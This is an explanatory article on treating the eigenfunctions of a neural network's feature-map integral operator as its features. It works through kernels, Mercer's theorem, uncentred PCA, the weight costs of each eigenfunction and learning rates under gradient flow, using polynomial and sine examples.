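# Eigenfunctions of a Neural Network's Feature Map as Its Features

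## What are feature maps, kernels and integral operators?

The eigenfunctions of a neural network's feature map are functions of the network's input. They depend on the activations of the network's last hidden layer and the distribution of the data, and each has an eigenvalue that gives its strength. Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024), in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed treating these functions as the network's features. The underlying mathematics is more than a century old and comes from the theory of integral equations. It generalizes the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, from vectors to functions.

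### A feature map and a linear last layer

A neural network turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by way of a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it: it forms weighted sums and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The last layer usually stops at the weighted sums. Everything before it therefore amounts to one complicated function, the feature map Φ, which turns x into p numbers, Φ_1(x) to Φ_p(x). The count p is the width. A network with a single output then has the form

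f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b,

where w is a list of p weights, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant, the bias. A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs, each with its own w and b, and all ten share one Φ. Most architectures fit this scheme, as Nam and colleagues point out. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks differ in how they compute Φ, and so do the original transformers.

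Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce a measure of error, such as the average squared difference between f(x) and a target function f*(x). The parameters are w, b and the weights inside Φ. If only w and b change, f is a linear model, and training only determines how much each activation contributes to the output. Changing the weights inside Φ changes the activations themselves. Even then, the network at any single moment is a linear combination of p known functions, so it can be analyzed with linear algebra.

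### Functions as vectors

Two vectors have a dot product, and from it follow lengths and angles. A function can have them too. It is a list of values, one for each possible input, only the list may be infinitely long, so an average has to replace the sum. The average needs a rule for how often each input occurs. That rule is the data distribution q, the probability distribution from which the inputs come. The inner product of two functions is

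⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x) g(x)], with x drawn from q,

where E stands for the average. The length of f is the square root of ⟨f, f⟩, its root mean square. Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, and a set of functions is orthonormal if its members are orthogonal to each other and each has mean square one. With this inner product, the functions of finite mean square form a Hilbert space, a space of possibly infinite dimension in which the usual geometry of lengths, angles and projections still works.

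The analogy is exact on a finite dataset. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) take q to be the uniform distribution over the N points of a dataset. A function is then a vector of its values at those points, and the inner product is the dot product divided by N.

Whether two functions are orthogonal depends on the choice of q. Take sin(x) and sin(2x), with x uniform on the interval from 0 to 2π. Their product averages to zero, so they are orthogonal. Each has mean square ½, so √2 sin(x) and √2 sin(2x) are orthonormal. Nam and colleagues contrast this with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, under which the same functions are not orthogonal. Their product equals (cos(x) − cos(3x))/2, and the average of cos(kx) under this Gaussian is e^(−k²/2), so the inner product is (e^(−1/2) − e^(−9/2))/2, or about 0.298. Dividing by the functions' lengths, about 0.66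 and 0.71, gives a cosine of 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees.

Likewise, a network's feature map is a fixed rule that exists without any data, but the statistics of the network's activations depend on the images it receives. They will differ between MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format.

### Kernels and integral operators

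A kernel K(x, x') is a function of two inputs that measures how similar they are. It must be symmetric, and it must be positive semi-definite: for any finite set of inputs, the table of all their pairwise similarities is a matrix without negative eigenvalues. Every feature map supplies one, the feature kernel

K(x, x') = Φ(x)·Φ(x'),

which is large when two inputs produce strong activations in the same pattern. The converse holds as well, and *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) includes it in its definition of a kernel: any kernel is the inner product of some feature map, though possibly one with infinitely many entries. That feature map is not unique. Rotating the p-dimensional space of activations changes every single activation and leaves every dot product alone, so the kernel carries no record of which neuron did what.

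An integral operator makes a kernel act on functions as a matrix acts on vectors. A matrix M sends a vector v to a new vector whose i-th entry is the sum over j of M_ij v_j. Put an input x in place of the row number i, another input x' in place of the column number j, and an average over q in place of the sum:

(A f)(x) = E[K(x, x') f(x')], with x' drawn from q.

The operator A is like a matrix with a continuum of rows and columns. Its output at x is an average of f over the distribution q, in which inputs more similar to x get more weight. If q consists of N equally likely data points, A is an N-by-N matrix with entries K(x_i, x_j)/N. An eigenfunction of A is a function e that A only rescales, so that A e = ρ e, where ρ is its eigenvalue.

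For example, the feature map Φ(x) = (2 sin(x), sin(2x)) has the kernel 4 sin(x) sin(x') + sin(2x) sin(2x'). When x is again uniform from 0 to 2π, A applied to sin(x) is the sum of two terms. The first is 4 sin(x) times the average of sin²(x'), which is ½. The second is sin(2x) times the average of sin(2x') sin(x'), which is zero. The sum is 2 sin(x), so sin(x) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 2. Similarly, sin(2x) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ½. A maps every function orthogonal to both sines, such as cos(x), to zero.

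Under the Gaussian, the cross term is nonzero, so A maps sin(x) to roughly 1.73 sin(x) + 0.30 sin(2x), and sin(x) is no longer an eigenfunction. The leading eigenfunction is now proportional to about sin(x) + 0.20 sin(2x), with eigenvalue 1.97. Only the distribution has changed; the kernel is the same. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) makes the general point that a kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions can change when the distribution does.

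### Two theorems

Unlike those in the example, the eigenfunctions of a real network are not easy to guess, and we need a theorem to be sure that they exist and that there are enough of them.

The spectral theorem for compact self-adjoint operators is the counterpart of the fact that every symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. "Self-adjoint" means that ⟨f, A g⟩ = ⟨A f, g⟩ for all f and g, which follows here from the symmetry of the kernel. "Compact" means, in a Hilbert space, that operators of finite rank (those whose outputs all lie in a space of finite dimension) approximate A as closely as one likes. For such an operator there are orthonormal eigenfunctions e_1, e_2, … with real, non-zero eigenvalues ρ_1, ρ_2, …, and

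A f = Σ_k ρ_k ⟨e_k, f⟩ e_k.

The integral operator splits f into its components along the eigenfunctions, multiplies each component by its eigenvalue, and adds the results. If there are infinitely many eigenvalues, they shrink towards zero. If the kernel is positive semi-definite, they are all positive, and the spectrum is the list of them from the largest down. When two eigenvalues are equal, the theorem determines only the plane that their eigenfunctions span, so any orthonormal pair in that plane can serve as the eigenfunctions.

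The conditions are mild even for infinite families of activations, where *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) requires little more than that the activations have finite mean square. A finite width p is simpler because every output of A is a linear combination of the same p activations, so A has finite rank.

Mercer's theorem, which the mathematician James Mercer published in 1909, concerns the kernel itself. If K is continuous and positive semi-definite on a closed, bounded interval, then

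K(x, x') = Σ_k ρ_k e_k(x) e_k(x'),

and the sum converges uniformly, that is, at the same pace for all pairs of inputs. Later versions of the theorem allow much more general input spaces and distributions. For kernels that are not continuous, the sum still converges on average, though not necessarily at every point. In the two-sine example the formula reads 2·(√2 sin(x))(√2 sin(x')) + ½·(√2 sin(2x))(√2 sin(2x')), which is indeed the kernel above.

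It follows that the functions √ρ_k e_k(x) also form a feature map for K, with entries orthogonal to each other. If we set x' = x and average over q, we find that the eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x). For a feature kernel, this average is the mean squared length of the activation vector, so each eigenvalue is a share of the total activity. In the example, the eigenvalues add up to 2 + ½ = 2.5.

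### Frozen features, lazy training and rich training

All of this assumes a fixed Φ, but ordinary training changes Φ. A separate set of terms describes how much it changes.

In the extreme case of frozen features, Φ stays fixed at its random initialization and only the last layer trains. Nam and colleagues call this "coefficient learning". In their experiments, a five-layer convolutional network with frozen features needed a width of at least 1,000 to fit the whole MNIST training set without error, while a width of 20 was enough when all layers trained. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they estimate that frozen features require a width roughly equal to the number of training images.

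The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced, is the inner product of two inputs' gradients. An input's gradient lists how fast the output f(x) changes with each parameter of the network. The kernel determines how a gradient step that corrects the output at x' shifts the output at x. The feature kernel is one part of it, because the derivative of w·Φ(x) + b with respect to the weights w is Φ(x). The derivative with respect to b is 1, so the neural tangent kernel equals Φ(x)·Φ(x') + 1 plus whatever the weights inside Φ contribute. In general this kernel is random at initialisation and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with their scaling of the weights, it becomes deterministic and stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers.

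In lazy training, a network behaves like its linearisation around the initial parameters, which is a linear model with fixed features. The term comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), which attributes the effect more to the scale of the model's output than to the model's size. If the output of almost any parametric model is multiplied by a large factor and its initial value is kept near zero, the parameters hardly need to change. Infinite width does not by itself make training lazy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that some infinite-width limits are not lazy and can perform better.

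Lazy training and frozen features are easy to confuse. In lazy training, every parameter moves a little and the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. If the features are frozen, the hidden weights do not move, and the fixed kernel that governs learning is the feature kernel plus a constant for the bias.

In rich training, the features change substantially. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the effective kernel as evolving towards the target function, which helps most when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task. Lazy and rich training are two ends of a scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the contrast between them among the field's simplifying limits. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that intermediate regimes generalise best for some tasks.

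The boundary of feature learning also depends on the definition. Nam and colleagues count any change in Φ, even at one input, as feature learning. Taken literally, this definition includes a finite network whose hidden weights have barely changed. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), theorists more commonly look for change in the neural tangent kernel.

### The several meanings of "feature"

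In work on kernels and linear models, a feature is usually one entry of Φ(x), so in a network it is one activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations a trained network performs, use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in activation space, and components of circuits (small subnetworks that drive a particular behaviour) as features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature is any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and strengthening or suppressing it should change the associated behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word can also mean a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the positive sentiment of a sentence.

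Nam and colleagues added the eigenfunction to this list in 2024. In a successor paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they went back to calling the activations features, and treated them as random variables because the inputs are random. The two usages can refer to quite different objects. If we replace the activations 2 sin(x) and sin(2x) from the earlier example with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the kernel is unchanged because this is a rotation followed by a reflection. With x uniform from 0 to 2π, the eigenfunctions are therefore still the two pure sines, but neither of the new activations is a pure sine.

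## How does a network's feature map yield eigenfunctions?

If we put the feature kernel into the integral operator of the previous section, we get the feature operator T, which Nam and colleagues define as

T[f](x') = E[Φ(x)·Φ(x') f(x)], with x drawn from q.

If a network takes images as input, the function f assigns a number to every possible image, so no computer could store it as a table. The eigenfunctions of T still take little compute to find, because the width p is finite and the problem reduces to finding the eigenvectors of a p-by-p matrix.

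### From an operator to a matrix

The average in the definition runs over x, and Φ(x') does not depend on x. We can therefore move it outside:

T[f](x') = Φ(x')·c, where c = E[Φ(x) f(x)].

The list c contains the inner product of f with each of the p activations. T first computes these p numbers from f, then uses them as weights to combine the activations into a new function. Two functions with the same c therefore have the same image under T, even if they differ in other ways.

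Suppose that e is an eigenfunction with an eigenvalue ρ other than zero. Then e equals T[e]/ρ, and since T[e] is a weighted sum of activations, so is e. We can write it as e(x) = a·Φ(x), with a list a of p weights that we still have to find. For this function, c is the average of Φ(x) times Φ(x)·a, which is M a, where

M = E[Φ(x)Φ(x)ᵀ]

is the p-by-p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of activations i and j. It follows that

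T[a·Φ] = (M a)·Φ.

Applying T to a weighted sum of activations therefore multiplies the weights by M. If u is an eigenvector of M, with M u = ρ u, then T[u·Φ] = ρ (u·Φ), so u·Φ is an eigenfunction of T with the same eigenvalue.

Conversely, suppose e is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ρ ≠ 0, and let c = E[Φ(x) e(x)], so that e(x) = c·Φ(x)/ρ. Multiplying both sides by Φ(x) and averaging gives c = M c/ρ, or M c = ρ c. c cannot be all zeros, because then e would be zero too. T and M therefore have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

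It remains to give the eigenfunctions mean square one. The mean square of u·Φ is uᵀM u, which equals ρ if u has length one. With unit eigenvectors u_1, u_2, … of M, the eigenfunctions are

e_k(x) = u_k·Φ(x)/√ρ_k.

The eigenfunctions are orthogonal because the inner product of u_j·Φ and u_k·Φ is u_jᵀM u_k, which is zero when u_j and u_k are orthogonal eigenvectors of M. Their signs are arbitrary because −e_k is an equally valid eigenfunction.

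T and M differ in their zero eigenvalues. T sends every function orthogonal to all p activations to zero, and there are usually infinitely many such functions. M has at most p zero eigenvalues, and each one indicates a redundancy. If M u = 0, then the weighted sum u·Φ has mean square zero, so it vanishes on practically every input. This happens if one activation is a linear combination of the others, or if a neuron never responds to any of the data. A network of width p has at most p eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, and each redundancy reduces that number by one.

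The derivation also works in reverse, and then it expresses the activations through the eigenfunctions:

Φ(x) = Σ_k √ρ_k e_k(x) u_k.

Each eigenvector u_k is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and e_k(x) gives the amount of that pattern in the response to the input x. The two are easy to mix up because one calculation produces both. Nam and colleagues insist on the difference for a practical reason. An eigenfunction has a value at every input, including test images that played no part in computing M, so one can compare it with the correct answers on the test set. The eigenvector is only a list of p numbers. (M itself has to come from a sample of inputs, since nobody knows q exactly, and this introduces an error of its own.)

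### A worked example with three activations

For example, the feature map Φ(x) = (1, x, x²) has a single number x as its input and three activations. The entries of M are averages of powers of x. If x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the odd powers average to zero, x² averages to 1/3 and x⁴ to 1/5, so M has the rows (1, 0, 1/3), (0, 1/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 1/5).

The second activation, x, has a zero average product with the other two. The vector (0, 1, 0) is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/3, and the eigenfunction is x divided by √(1/3), which is √3·x. The other two eigenvectors mix the first and third activations. We find them from the smaller matrix with rows (1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/5), whose eigenvalues add up to 6/5 and multiply to 4/45. They are the solutions of

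ρ² − 1.2ρ + 4/45 = 0,

namely 1.121 and 0.079. The unit eigenvectors are (0.940, 0, 0.340) and (−0.340, 0, 0.940). Dividing by the square roots of the eigenvalues, 1.059 and 0.282, gives the eigenfunctions 0.888 + 0.322x² and −1.209 + 3.339x².

We can check the first eigenfunction against the definition of T. Its inner products with the three activations are 0.995, 0 and 0.360, so T turns it into 0.995 + 0.360x², which is 1.121 times the original function. The three eigenvalues add up to 1.533, which is also the sum of the activations' mean squares, 1, 1/3 and 1/5.

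The leading eigenfunction is fairly flat, rising from 0.89 in the middle of the interval to 1.21 at the ends. The second is a straight line, and the third is a parabola that crosses zero near x = ±0.60. All three are close to the Legendre polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials on this interval, which are 1, √3·x and −1.118 + 3.354x² when normalised to mean square one. Both sets are orthonormal and span the space of all quadratic functions, but only the eigenfunctions are each multiplied by a constant when T is applied. The constant function is not an eigenfunction, because T turns 1 into 1 + x²/3.

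A neural network's feature map can yield shapes similar to those from a hand-made one. Nam and colleagues plotted the first three eigenfunctions of an untrained four-layer network of width 1,000, whose input was a single number between −1 and 1. The eigenfunctions resembled orthogonal polynomials.

### The same feature map on other data

If x is now uniform from 0 to 1 and Φ stays the same, the matrix M has rows (1, 1/2, 1/3), (1/2, 1/3, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/4, 1/5), and is known in numerical analysis as the Hilbert matrix. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions compare as follows.

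| k | ρ_k, x from −1 to 1 | e_k(x), x from −1 to 1 | ρ_k, x from 0 to 1 | e_k(x), x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.121 | 0.888 + 0.322x² | 1.408 | 0.697 + 0.388x + 0.272x² |
| 2 | 0.333 | √3·x | 0.122 | −1.565 + 1.510x + 1.856x² |
| 3 | 0.079 | −1.209 + 3.339x² | 0.0027 | 2.46 − 13.77x + 13.28x² |

The kernel is still 1 + xx' + x²x'². The mean square of each activation is also unchanged, since x² and x⁴ have the same averages on both intervals, so the eigenvalues still add up to 1.533. Only the average products of different activations have changed. On the new interval x is never negative, so the second activation is no longer orthogonal to the other two, and √3·x is no longer an eigenfunction. Under the new distribution the old e_1 and e_2 still have mean square one, but their inner product is 0.91 instead of zero.

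The smallest eigenvalue has dropped by a factor of about 30. No straight line approximates x² well between −1 and 1, but one approximates it quite well between 0 and 1, so the third activation now adds little to the first two.

### Principal components without centring

Readers who know principal component analysis (PCA) will have recognised most of this. PCA looks for the directions in which a cloud of data points varies most. To apply it to a network's activations, one subtracts the mean activation vector m = E[Φ(x)] from every Φ(x), forms the covariance matrix C of what remains, and takes its eigenvectors. The projection of a data point onto an eigenvector is its score on that component. The feature operator skips the subtraction, and the two matrices differ by exactly the part that comes from the mean:

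M = C + m mᵀ.

The eigenfunction e_k is the score on the k-th component of an uncentred PCA, viewed as a function of the input and rescaled to have mean square one. Its eigenvalue is the mean square of the score before rescaling, whereas in ordinary PCA it would be the variance.

In the polynomial example, with x from −1 to 1, centring turns the constant activation into zero and the third activation into x² − 1/3. The two remaining activations, x and x² − 1/3, are uncorrelated, with variances 1/3 and 4/45 (about 0.333 and 0.089). Scaled to mean square one, they are the second and third Legendre polynomials. Centring removes one eigenfunction, leaves √3·x unchanged, and slightly alters the parabola and its eigenvalue.

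The activations are not centred here because the last layer of a network multiplies its weights by the raw activations, so the kernel that describes this layer is the raw inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x'). Subtracting the mean would give a different kernel. Without centring, the mean activation contributes to the eigendecomposition, and the first eigenfunction usually corresponds to it.

### Why the first eigenfunction is almost constant

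Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each neuron's mean activation is positive unless the neuron outputs zero on every input. The matrix m mᵀ then adds a single large eigenvalue to M in the direction of the mean vector m.

The size of this effect depends on the width. Suppose, as an idealisation, that all p activations are uncorrelated and have mean μ and variance s². Then M has one eigenvalue equal to s² + pμ² and p − 1 equal to s². The first grows with p because the means add up along one direction. If each neuron receives a standard Gaussian signal and applies a ReLU, then μ² is 0.159 and s² is 0.341. With 100 such neurons, the first eigenvalue is about 16.3 and the rest are 0.341.

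The inner product of the leading eigenfunction e_1 with the constant function 1 measures how close e_1 is to being constant. This overlap is the average of e_1, which equals (u_1·m)/√ρ_1, and a value of 1 would mean that e_1 is exactly constant. For the 100 idealised neurons, the overlap is 0.99. Even without the idealisation, the square of the overlap is at least 1 − σ²/|m|², because the first eigenvalue ρ_1 is at least |m|², the squared length of the mean vector, and the variance of u_1·Φ is at most σ², the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The overlap is therefore above 0.95 once |m|² is a little over ten times σ².

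Nam and colleagues report that the overlap between the first eigenfunction, e_1, and the constant function stayed above 0.95 throughout training in all but one of their experiments. The experiments included convolutional networks on digits and photographs and a small transformer that learned division modulo a prime number. At an overlap of 0.95, e_1 is only approximately constant. Almost a tenth of its mean square is still variation from input to input, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

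The exception is the small single-input network mentioned above, which learned a step function equal to 0 on one half of the interval and 1 on the other. During training, a single eigenfunction came to fit the step. Scaled to mean square one, this step has an overlap of only 0.71 with the constant function, so the exception would be expected if that eigenfunction was the leading one.

Nam and colleagues find it peculiar that the constant function persists. They point to a similar pattern in earlier work on hierarchical datasets and suggest that natural data may consistently put the constant function first. They may be right, but the calculation with idealised neurons produced the same pattern from positive activations and a reasonable width, without using any structure in the data. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about natural data until somebody repeats the measurement with activations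 centred on zero. In the two-sine feature map of the previous section, for instance, both activations average to zero when x is uniform from 0 to 2π, so T sends the constant function to zero.

In practice, researchers set the first eigenfunction aside. Nam and colleagues leave ρ_1 out when they interpret the spectrum. To compute the effective dimension, they count the first eigenfunction as one dimension and apply the entropy formula only to the others. Canatar and Pehlevan explain in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a constant component can obscure how well two kernels agree in the parts that vary, so they centre their kernels before comparing them.

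If e_1 were exactly constant, all other eigenfunctions would have mean zero and their eigenvalues would be variances, so T and ordinary PCA would agree from the second eigenfunction onwards. If e_1 is nearly constant, they nearly agree, though small eigenvalues can differ noticeably. In the polynomial example, the overlap is 0.995, but the last eigenvalue is 0.079 without centring and 0.089 with it.

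### Where the idea comes from

Schölkopf, Smola and Müller took the step from PCA to eigenfunctions of a kernel when they introduced kernel PCA, first in a technical report of December 1996 and then in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (1998). They wanted the principal components of data after a nonlinear feature map, even if the map had far too many entries to compute. In one of their examples, the features are all products of five pixels in a 16-by-16 image. There are nearly nine billion such products even if no pixel may occur twice, so the matrix M is too large to compute. With N data points, however, the N-by-N matrix of kernel values, divided by N, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the M of those points, for the same reason that T and M share theirs. Kernel PCA uses this matrix to find the components without computing the feature map. For the last layer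 of a neural network, M is usually the smaller matrix, because the width is perhaps a thousand and there are tens of thousands of images.

In kernel PCA the researcher chooses the kernel beforehand. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, instead took their kernels from a trained network, one per layer, to study how the representation of a task develops with depth. They computed the kernel matrix of a dataset at each layer, kept the d leading components, fitted a linear or logistic model to them and recorded its error. A low error at small d means that a few leading components contain the information about the task. In the networks they studied, the representations improved by this measure from layer to layer.

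Instead of the feature kernel, they used a Gaussian kernel on the activations a and a' of two inputs, exp(−|a − a'|²/2σ²), and for every d they chose the scale σ that gave the smallest error. The resulting components are nonlinear functions of the activations, and there can be many more of them than the layer has neurons. A linear last layer cannot form such functions, so the analysis describes what a more flexible classifier could do with the same activations.

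Canatar and Pehlevan removed this mismatch in 2022. For each layer, they took the plain inner product of the activations as the kernel and expanded it in eigenfunctions that are orthonormal over the data distribution. The kernel's rank is at most the layer's width. They also expanded the target function in these eigenfunctions, and used the term cumulative power for the share of the target's squared coefficients that belongs to the leading ones. Cumulative power plays much the same role as the error curves of Montavon and colleagues. They trained 48 variants of a residual network on CIFAR-10, kept the 36 with training accuracy above 95%, and examined ten layers in each. Alignment with the target, measured with centred kernels, was generally lowest in the first layer and highest in the last.

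By 2022, earlier work had introduced the operator and its eigenfunctions and had compared the eigenfunctions with the target. Nam and colleagues name Canatar and Pehlevan's work as the closest to their own. They added a definition and a second comparison, between the eigenfunctions and the function the network has learned, whether or not that function is correct. This comparison separates how many eigenfunctions a network uses from how well it performs.

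### Which function deserves the name?

The 2024 paper defines the network's features as the eigenfunctions e_k (Definition 3). This usage has some precedent, since Schölkopf and colleagues had already described kernel PCA as a method of feature extraction. The functions √ρ_k·e_k, which come from the same mathematics, are another candidate, and an appendix to the paper compares the two.

The rival functions, √ρ_k·e_k(x), equal u_k·Φ(x), so they are the activations after a rotation. In the polynomial example, with x from −1 to 1, they are 0.940 + 0.340x², x and −0.340 + 0.940x². If we write the network's output as a sum of these functions with coefficients θ_k, then the list θ is a rotated copy of the last layer's weights w. A rotation preserves lengths, so gradient descent on θ takes the same path as gradient descent on w and arrives at the same function. This equivalence doesn't hold for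 the normalised eigenfunctions e_k, because a gradient step on θ_k changes the amount of e_k in the output in proportion to ρ_k, while a step on the coefficient of e_k itself lacks that factor. Training on those coefficients would therefore take a different path.

The appendix derives a second argument from this. If the last layer has more weights than there are training examples, many functions fit the data equally well, and the eigenvalues strongly influence which of them training finds. For two models with the same features, training would always reach the same solution if the features are defined as √ρ_k·e_k, but might not if they are defined as e_k.

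However, two models can have the same eigenfunctions but different eigenvalues. If the features include the factor √ρ_k, the amount of feature k in the same input differs between these models, which Nam and colleagues also consider undesirable. The choice can also change which feature appears stronger within a single model. At x = 1 in the polynomial example, the normalised e_3 is 2.13 and e_1 is 1.21, so the third feature appears stronger. Including the factor √ρ_k changes these values to 0.60 and 1.28, which reverses the order.

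The paper uses e_k as the features and treats ρ_k separately, mainly because its measures use one or the other and never the product. This choice is for convenience and does little harm if both are reported, since e_k and ρ_k together contain the same information as √ρ_k·e_k. However, describing the "features" alone leaves out their strength, which is half of what determines how the last layer learns. The normalised e_k also still depend on the scale of the activations, since multiplying just one activation by a constant changes M and, in general, its eigenvectors.

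Later versions of the paper dropped this definition. A retitled revision by Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, calls the k-th activation the k-th feature. So does the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), whose glossary reserves the word "feature" for the activations of the last hidden layer and lists the eigenfunctions separately. An appendix now describes the eigenfunctions as orthonormalised features and says to use the weighted functions √ρ_k·e_k to represent the features' intensity, which is the side of the argument that lost in 2024. Nam and colleagues still use the old definition when they discuss their results, writing that a network "uses only 100 features (eigenfunctions)" although its last hidden layer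 has 4,096 activations.

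## What does the spectrum say about what the last layer can represent and learn?

The eigenvalue ρ_k measures the strength of the eigenfunction e_k. The last layer can represent a function made of weak eigenfunctions as exactly as one made of strong ones, but it needs larger weights to do so, and gradient descent takes longer to find them.

### Which functions the last layer can express

In the formulas below, the bias b is the weight of an extra activation that always equals 1, like the first entry of the feature map (1, x, x²). The output is then w·Φ(x), and varying w gives every linear combination of the activations.

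Each eigenfunction with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted sum of the activations, and each activation is a weighted sum of these eigenfunctions, so the two sets span the same space. The last layer can express exactly the linear combinations of these eigenfunctions. The dimension of this space is the number of positive eigenvalues, and their sizes don't affect which functions the layer can express.

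For example, if the feature map is (1, x, x²) with x uniform from −1 to 1, dividing the third activation by ten lowers the third eigenvalue from 0.079 to 0.0009. The last layer can still produce every quadratic function, but it needs a weight of 10 instead of 1 to output x².

The last layer cannot represent functions with eigenvalue zero. For example, x³ is not quadratic, and the closest the last layer can get to it is 0.6x, which accounts for 84% of the mean square of x³. No weights recover the other 16%. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) shows that when the training set is limited, the missing part adds further error by acting like noise on the labels, because the model fits it with the functions it can represent.

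### What a function costs in weights

Let f be a function that the last layer can express, and let c_k = ⟨f, e_k⟩ be its coefficients, so that f = Σ_k c_k e_k. If we describe the weights by their components θ_k = u_k·w along the eigenvectors of M, the output becomes

w·Φ(x) = Σ_k θ_k √ρ_k e_k(x).

Comparing coefficients gives θ_k = c_k/√ρ_k. Since θ is a rotated copy of w, the squared length of w is the sum of the θ_k². If M has zero eigenvalues, w may also have components along the corresponding eigenvectors. They make w longer without changing the output, so the shortest w has none, and its squared length is

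|w|² = Σ_k c_k²/ρ_k.

The function e_k by itself therefore costs 1/ρ_k.

We can check this on x². With Φ = (1, x, x²), the weights are (0, 0, 1), and their squared norm is 1. The coefficients of x² are c_1 = 0.360, c_2 = 0 and c_3 = 0.265. Their squares, 0.130 and 0.070, add up to 0.2, the average of x⁴. Dividing the squares by the eigenvalues 1.121 and 0.079 gives 0.116 and 0.884, which add up to 1. The third eigenfunction accounts for about a third of the mean square of x² but 88% of the squared norm of the weights. In the version with the third activation divided by ten, the squared norm for x² is 100.

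The formula also explains why the finite width mattered in the argument about expressible functions. With infinitely many eigenfunctions, a function can have finite mean square but require weights of infinite length. For instance, if ρ_k = 1/k² and c_k = 1/k, the c_k² have a finite sum, but every c_k²/ρ_k equals 1, so their sum is infinite. Finite combinations of eigenfunctions can still come arbitrarily close to this function.

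The length of the shortest w that produces f is the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a w of finite length can produce. Kernel regression, which Canatar and colleagues analyse, minimises the squared error on the training data plus a penalty on this norm. Many neural networks are trained with a similar penalty, called weight decay. If we fix Φ and choose the w that minimises ½E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + ½λ|w|², where λ sets the size of the penalty, the k-th coefficient of the resulting f is ρ_k/(ρ_k + λ) times that of the target f*. In the polynomial example with λ = 0.1, the first coefficient is 92% of the target's, but the third is only 44%.

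When many functions fit the training examples, gradient descent from zero weights finds the one that needs the smallest weight norm, even without an explicit penalty. In his doctoral thesis, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, Nam (2024) demonstrates this with two ten-parameter linear models trained on four data points. Both are sums of the same ten sine waves, but one multiplies the k-th wave by k⁻⁴ and the other by k⁴. They can express the same functions, but with very different weight norms. After training, the first model joined the points with a slow wave and the second with a fast one. Which model predicts new points better depends on the target.

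### How fast gradient descent finds the weights

Now keep Φ fixed, train the last layer on the squared error L = ½E[(f(x) − f*(x))²], and suppose that the data are unlimited, so that the average runs over the whole distribution q. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps. Each weight then changes continuously, at the rate

dw_i/dt = −∂L/∂w_i = −E[(f(x) − f*(x)) Φ_i(x)].

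The output at an input x' is the sum of the w_i Φ_i(x'), so it changes at the rate

df(x')/dt = −E[(f(x) − f*(x)) Φ(x)·Φ(x')].

The right-hand side is the feature operator applied to the error, with a minus sign:

df/dt = −T[f − f*].

Next, take the inner product of both sides with e_k. Write a_k for the output's coefficient ⟨f, e_k⟩, and let c_k now stand for the target's coefficient ⟨f*, e_k⟩. Because T is symmetric and T[e_k] = ρ_k e_k, the equation becomes

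da_k/dt = −ρ_k (a_k − c_k).

If the output is zero at the start, the solution is

a_k(t) = c_k (1 − exp(−ρ_k t)).

The last layer learns the component of the target along each eigenfunction independently of all the others, and the eigenvalue is the rate. This property is the main reason why Nam and colleagues chose the eigenfunctions of T in the first place. With a learning rate η, the exponent becomes −ηρ_k t. (Their 2024 derivation defines the squared error without the ½, which should double the exponent, but the factor of two disappears in the last line. It only changes the unit of time.)

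The following table lists what each eigenfunction contributes in the polynomial example when the target is x². The last column is the time it takes the error along e_k to halve, (ln 2)/ρ_k.

| k | ρ_k | share of all eigenvalues | share of the mean square of x² | cost in weights | time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.121 | 73% | 65% | 0.116 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 22% | 0% | 0 | 2.08 |
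| 3 | 0.079 | 5% | 35% | 0.884 | 8.74 |

Training is about 14 times slower along e_3 than along e_1. At time 5, it is practically complete along e_1 but only a third complete along e_3. The output is then roughly 0.21 + 0.40x², a flattened version of the target. The mean squared error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.032, and nearly all of the remaining error lies along e_3.

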